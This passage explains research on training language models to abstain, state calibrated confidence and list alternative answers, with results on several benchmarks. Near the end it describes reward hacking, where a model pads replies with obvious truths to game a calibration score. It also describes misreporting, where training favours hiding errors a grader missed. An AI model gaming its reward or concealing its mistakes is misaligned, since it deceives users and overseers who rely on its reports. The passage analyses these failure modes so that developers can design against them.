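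An earlier attempt with the same penalty had failed because the model abstained about equally often whatever the target. He and colleagues traced the failure to GRPO, a common training algorithm. In GRPO, the model writes a group of replies to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each reply.

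Suppose a group has four wrong answers and four abstentions. At a 50% target, the wrong answers earn −1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Each wrong answer gets a training signal of −1 and each abstention +1. At a 90% target, the wrong answers earn −9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5. The signals are again −1 and +1, so the larger penalty has no effect. It can matter only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which were rare.

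He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation. The signals in this example then become ±0.5 at a 50% target and ±4.5 at 90%. Such large values can make training unstable, so they multiplied all rewards by a factor that gradually shrank to 1 − t by the end of training. A right answer then earned 1 − t and a wrong one −t. An answer with probability p of being right therefore had an expected reward of p − t, which was still positive only when p exceeded the target t.

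With this method, Qwen3-4B learned to follow the target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

If the model had exactly these rates on 100 questions, it would answer 81 of them at the 10% target, 55 correctly and 26 incorrectly. At the 90% target, it would answer 51, with 41 right and 10 wrong. The stricter target removes 16 wrong answers and 14 right ones, which is worthwhile when wrong answers do serious harm but not when they do little.

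Learning to abstain didn't make the model's answers more accurate. With abstention switched off, the 4B model got 57.4% of all test questions right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained on correctness alone. For a 30B model, the figures were 64.1% and 64.0%.

The method worked better on some subjects than on others. On AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy on the problems the model attempted generally met or exceeded the target, even for targets slightly above those used in training. At low targets, the model avoided many wrong answers while giving almost as many right ones as before.

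The method failed badly on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions. The 4B model's accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points over ten targets from 0 to 90%, compared with 39 points for correctness training. This implies that only about 8% of the model's attempted answers were right. The model declined more questions, which raised its average score under the 1 − t and −t marking from −0.213 to −0.107, but declining every question would have scored 0.

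He and colleagues trained models on mathematics and on questions with supplied documents. Neither gives a model much practice at recognising that it has never learned a fact such as somebody's birthday, and abstention would help most in those cases.

### Stating several answers

A model can also report its uncertainty by listing several answers with a probability for each. A user who asked about Australia's capital would then see both Canberra and Sydney in every reply, instead of seeing only Sydney in some replies.

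Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to consider the possibilities in one chain of reasoning and then give three different answers, each with a confidence. Its reward was one point for every correct answer, minus the average Brier penalty on the three confidences. In one example, the patient was underweight, feverish and coughing blood, and the model answered tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%.

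The medical test, DDXPlus, has several acceptable diagnoses for many patients. Puri and colleagues compared a single list of three diagnoses with three separate replies from a model trained to give one answer.

| Training | Correct diagnoses per set of three | Accuracy of one answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer, correctness reward | 0.62 | 50% |
| Three answers, correctness reward | 0.79 | 42% |
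| One answer with confidence | 0.65 | 55% |
| Three answers with confidences | 0.77 | 43% |

For the models that list three answers, the last column gives the accuracy of the first answer. The lists contained more correct diagnoses, but their first answers were less accurate than those of the model trained to give one answer. A list could help a doctor decide what to rule out, but the single-answer model would be better for somebody who reads only the first line. Lists also saved computation, since a list of three took 57% as many tokens as three separate replies under the correctness reward.

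Accuracy doesn't always fall. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the first program on the list was right 49% of the time under the correctness reward, compared with 29% for the model trained to write one program. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the first answer on the list and the single answer were each right 19% of the time.

Calibration also varied between datasets. The calibration error for the first answer's confidence was only 0.01 on the medical questions but 0.31 on HotpotQA, where the model trained to give one answer with a confidence had an error of 0.13. The model had learned to treat its list as complete, so its three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although the right answer was in the list less than 30% of the time. A model that has never seen a person's birthday could make the same mistake by giving three dates 33% each, when the three together should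 get less than 1%.

### Training for honesty

All these methods need an answer key, and most produce a number or an explicit refusal. In ordinary conversation there is often no key, and a model conveys its confidence through its tone.

As Damani and colleagues describe it, Elias Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained a speaker model's tone by rewarding it according to how confident a listener judged it to be. The aim is to keep listeners from accepting a claim as fact when the speaker is unsure of it. According to Tan and colleagues, models trained this way abstained more when they were unsure. This could help with the goldfish model that says "three seconds" and "months" in the same certain tone, because its wording would have to reflect its uncertainty even if it never gave a percentage. It wouldn't necessarily make the model say "months" more often.

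Other researchers fine-tune a model on examples of well-calibrated confidence. After writing TruthfulQA, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state how likely an answer was to be right, using its measured accuracy as the label. If GPT-3 got 30% of some type of question right, the label for its answers to those questions would be 30%. This kind of training is meant to change the confidence a model states without changing its answers.

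In longer replies, a model can attach a confidence to every sentence. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method that does this and scores each confidence with log loss, based on whether a judge finds the sentence correct. Rewarding calibration alone has the same weakness here as with short answers, and the weakness is easier to exploit in free text. A model could fill its reply with obvious truths, assign 100% confidence to each and earn the best possible score without answering the question. The developer therefore also needs to reward useful content.

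A model can also learn to report its mistakes after it has answered, but the effect of training depends on whether the report changes the reward for the answer. Suppose a grader has missed an error and given the answer 1 point, and the model would lose that point by confessing. If an honest report earns less than 1 point, training favours concealment. If the report has a separate reward and can't reduce the answer's score, the model loses no points by admitting the error. The combined correctness and Brier reward has a similar separation, because the answer's point depends only on the answer key and low confidence can't take it away. Human graders remove this separation when they mark down hesitant replies.

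These confidence reports come after the answer, so a false answer stands unless somebody acts on them. A program could discard any answer to which the model gives less than 50% confidence and ask again. That would catch many falsehoods sampled by chance, provided the model gives them low confidence, but it would miss errors that the model rates as probably true.

Training a model to prefer truth to plausible text has to change which answers it gives. A correctness reward does this on questions with reliable answer keys, and it can make a rare truth more probable than a common myth. Damani and colleagues left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, so their reward did not favour the original base rates. Correctness training on HotpotQA raised accuracy by 23 percentage points on that dataset, but by less than one point on the six others. The model had probably become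 better at finding answers in supplied paragraphs, which doesn't add to its knowledge of trivia.

Even when calibration training works perfectly, a model can still state myths with high confidence. Suppose nearly all documents agree on the answer to each of 100 questions. The documents are right about 95 of them and repeat a myth about the other 5, and the model has no way to tell which are which. The best policy under the combined reward is to give the popular answer every time with 95% confidence. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but it states all five myths with 95% confidence. To do better, it needs some sign that distinguishes myths from well-known facts, such as articles that debunk the myths.

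Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mention a method that uses a base model's confidence to correct the confidence of its post-trained version. The method needs no answer key, and base models are usually better calibrated. But the same problem limits it, because a base model's confidence in a myth partly reflects how often people repeat the myth. The correction can therefore restore a base rate that post-training had reduced.

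Training for other purposes can make models less honest. Damani and colleagues cite results from AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline questions they can't answer, showing that training models to reason often made them worse at this. Released models also differ widely in how often they abstain. In the SimpleQA comparison, GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions, while o4-mini declined hardly any.
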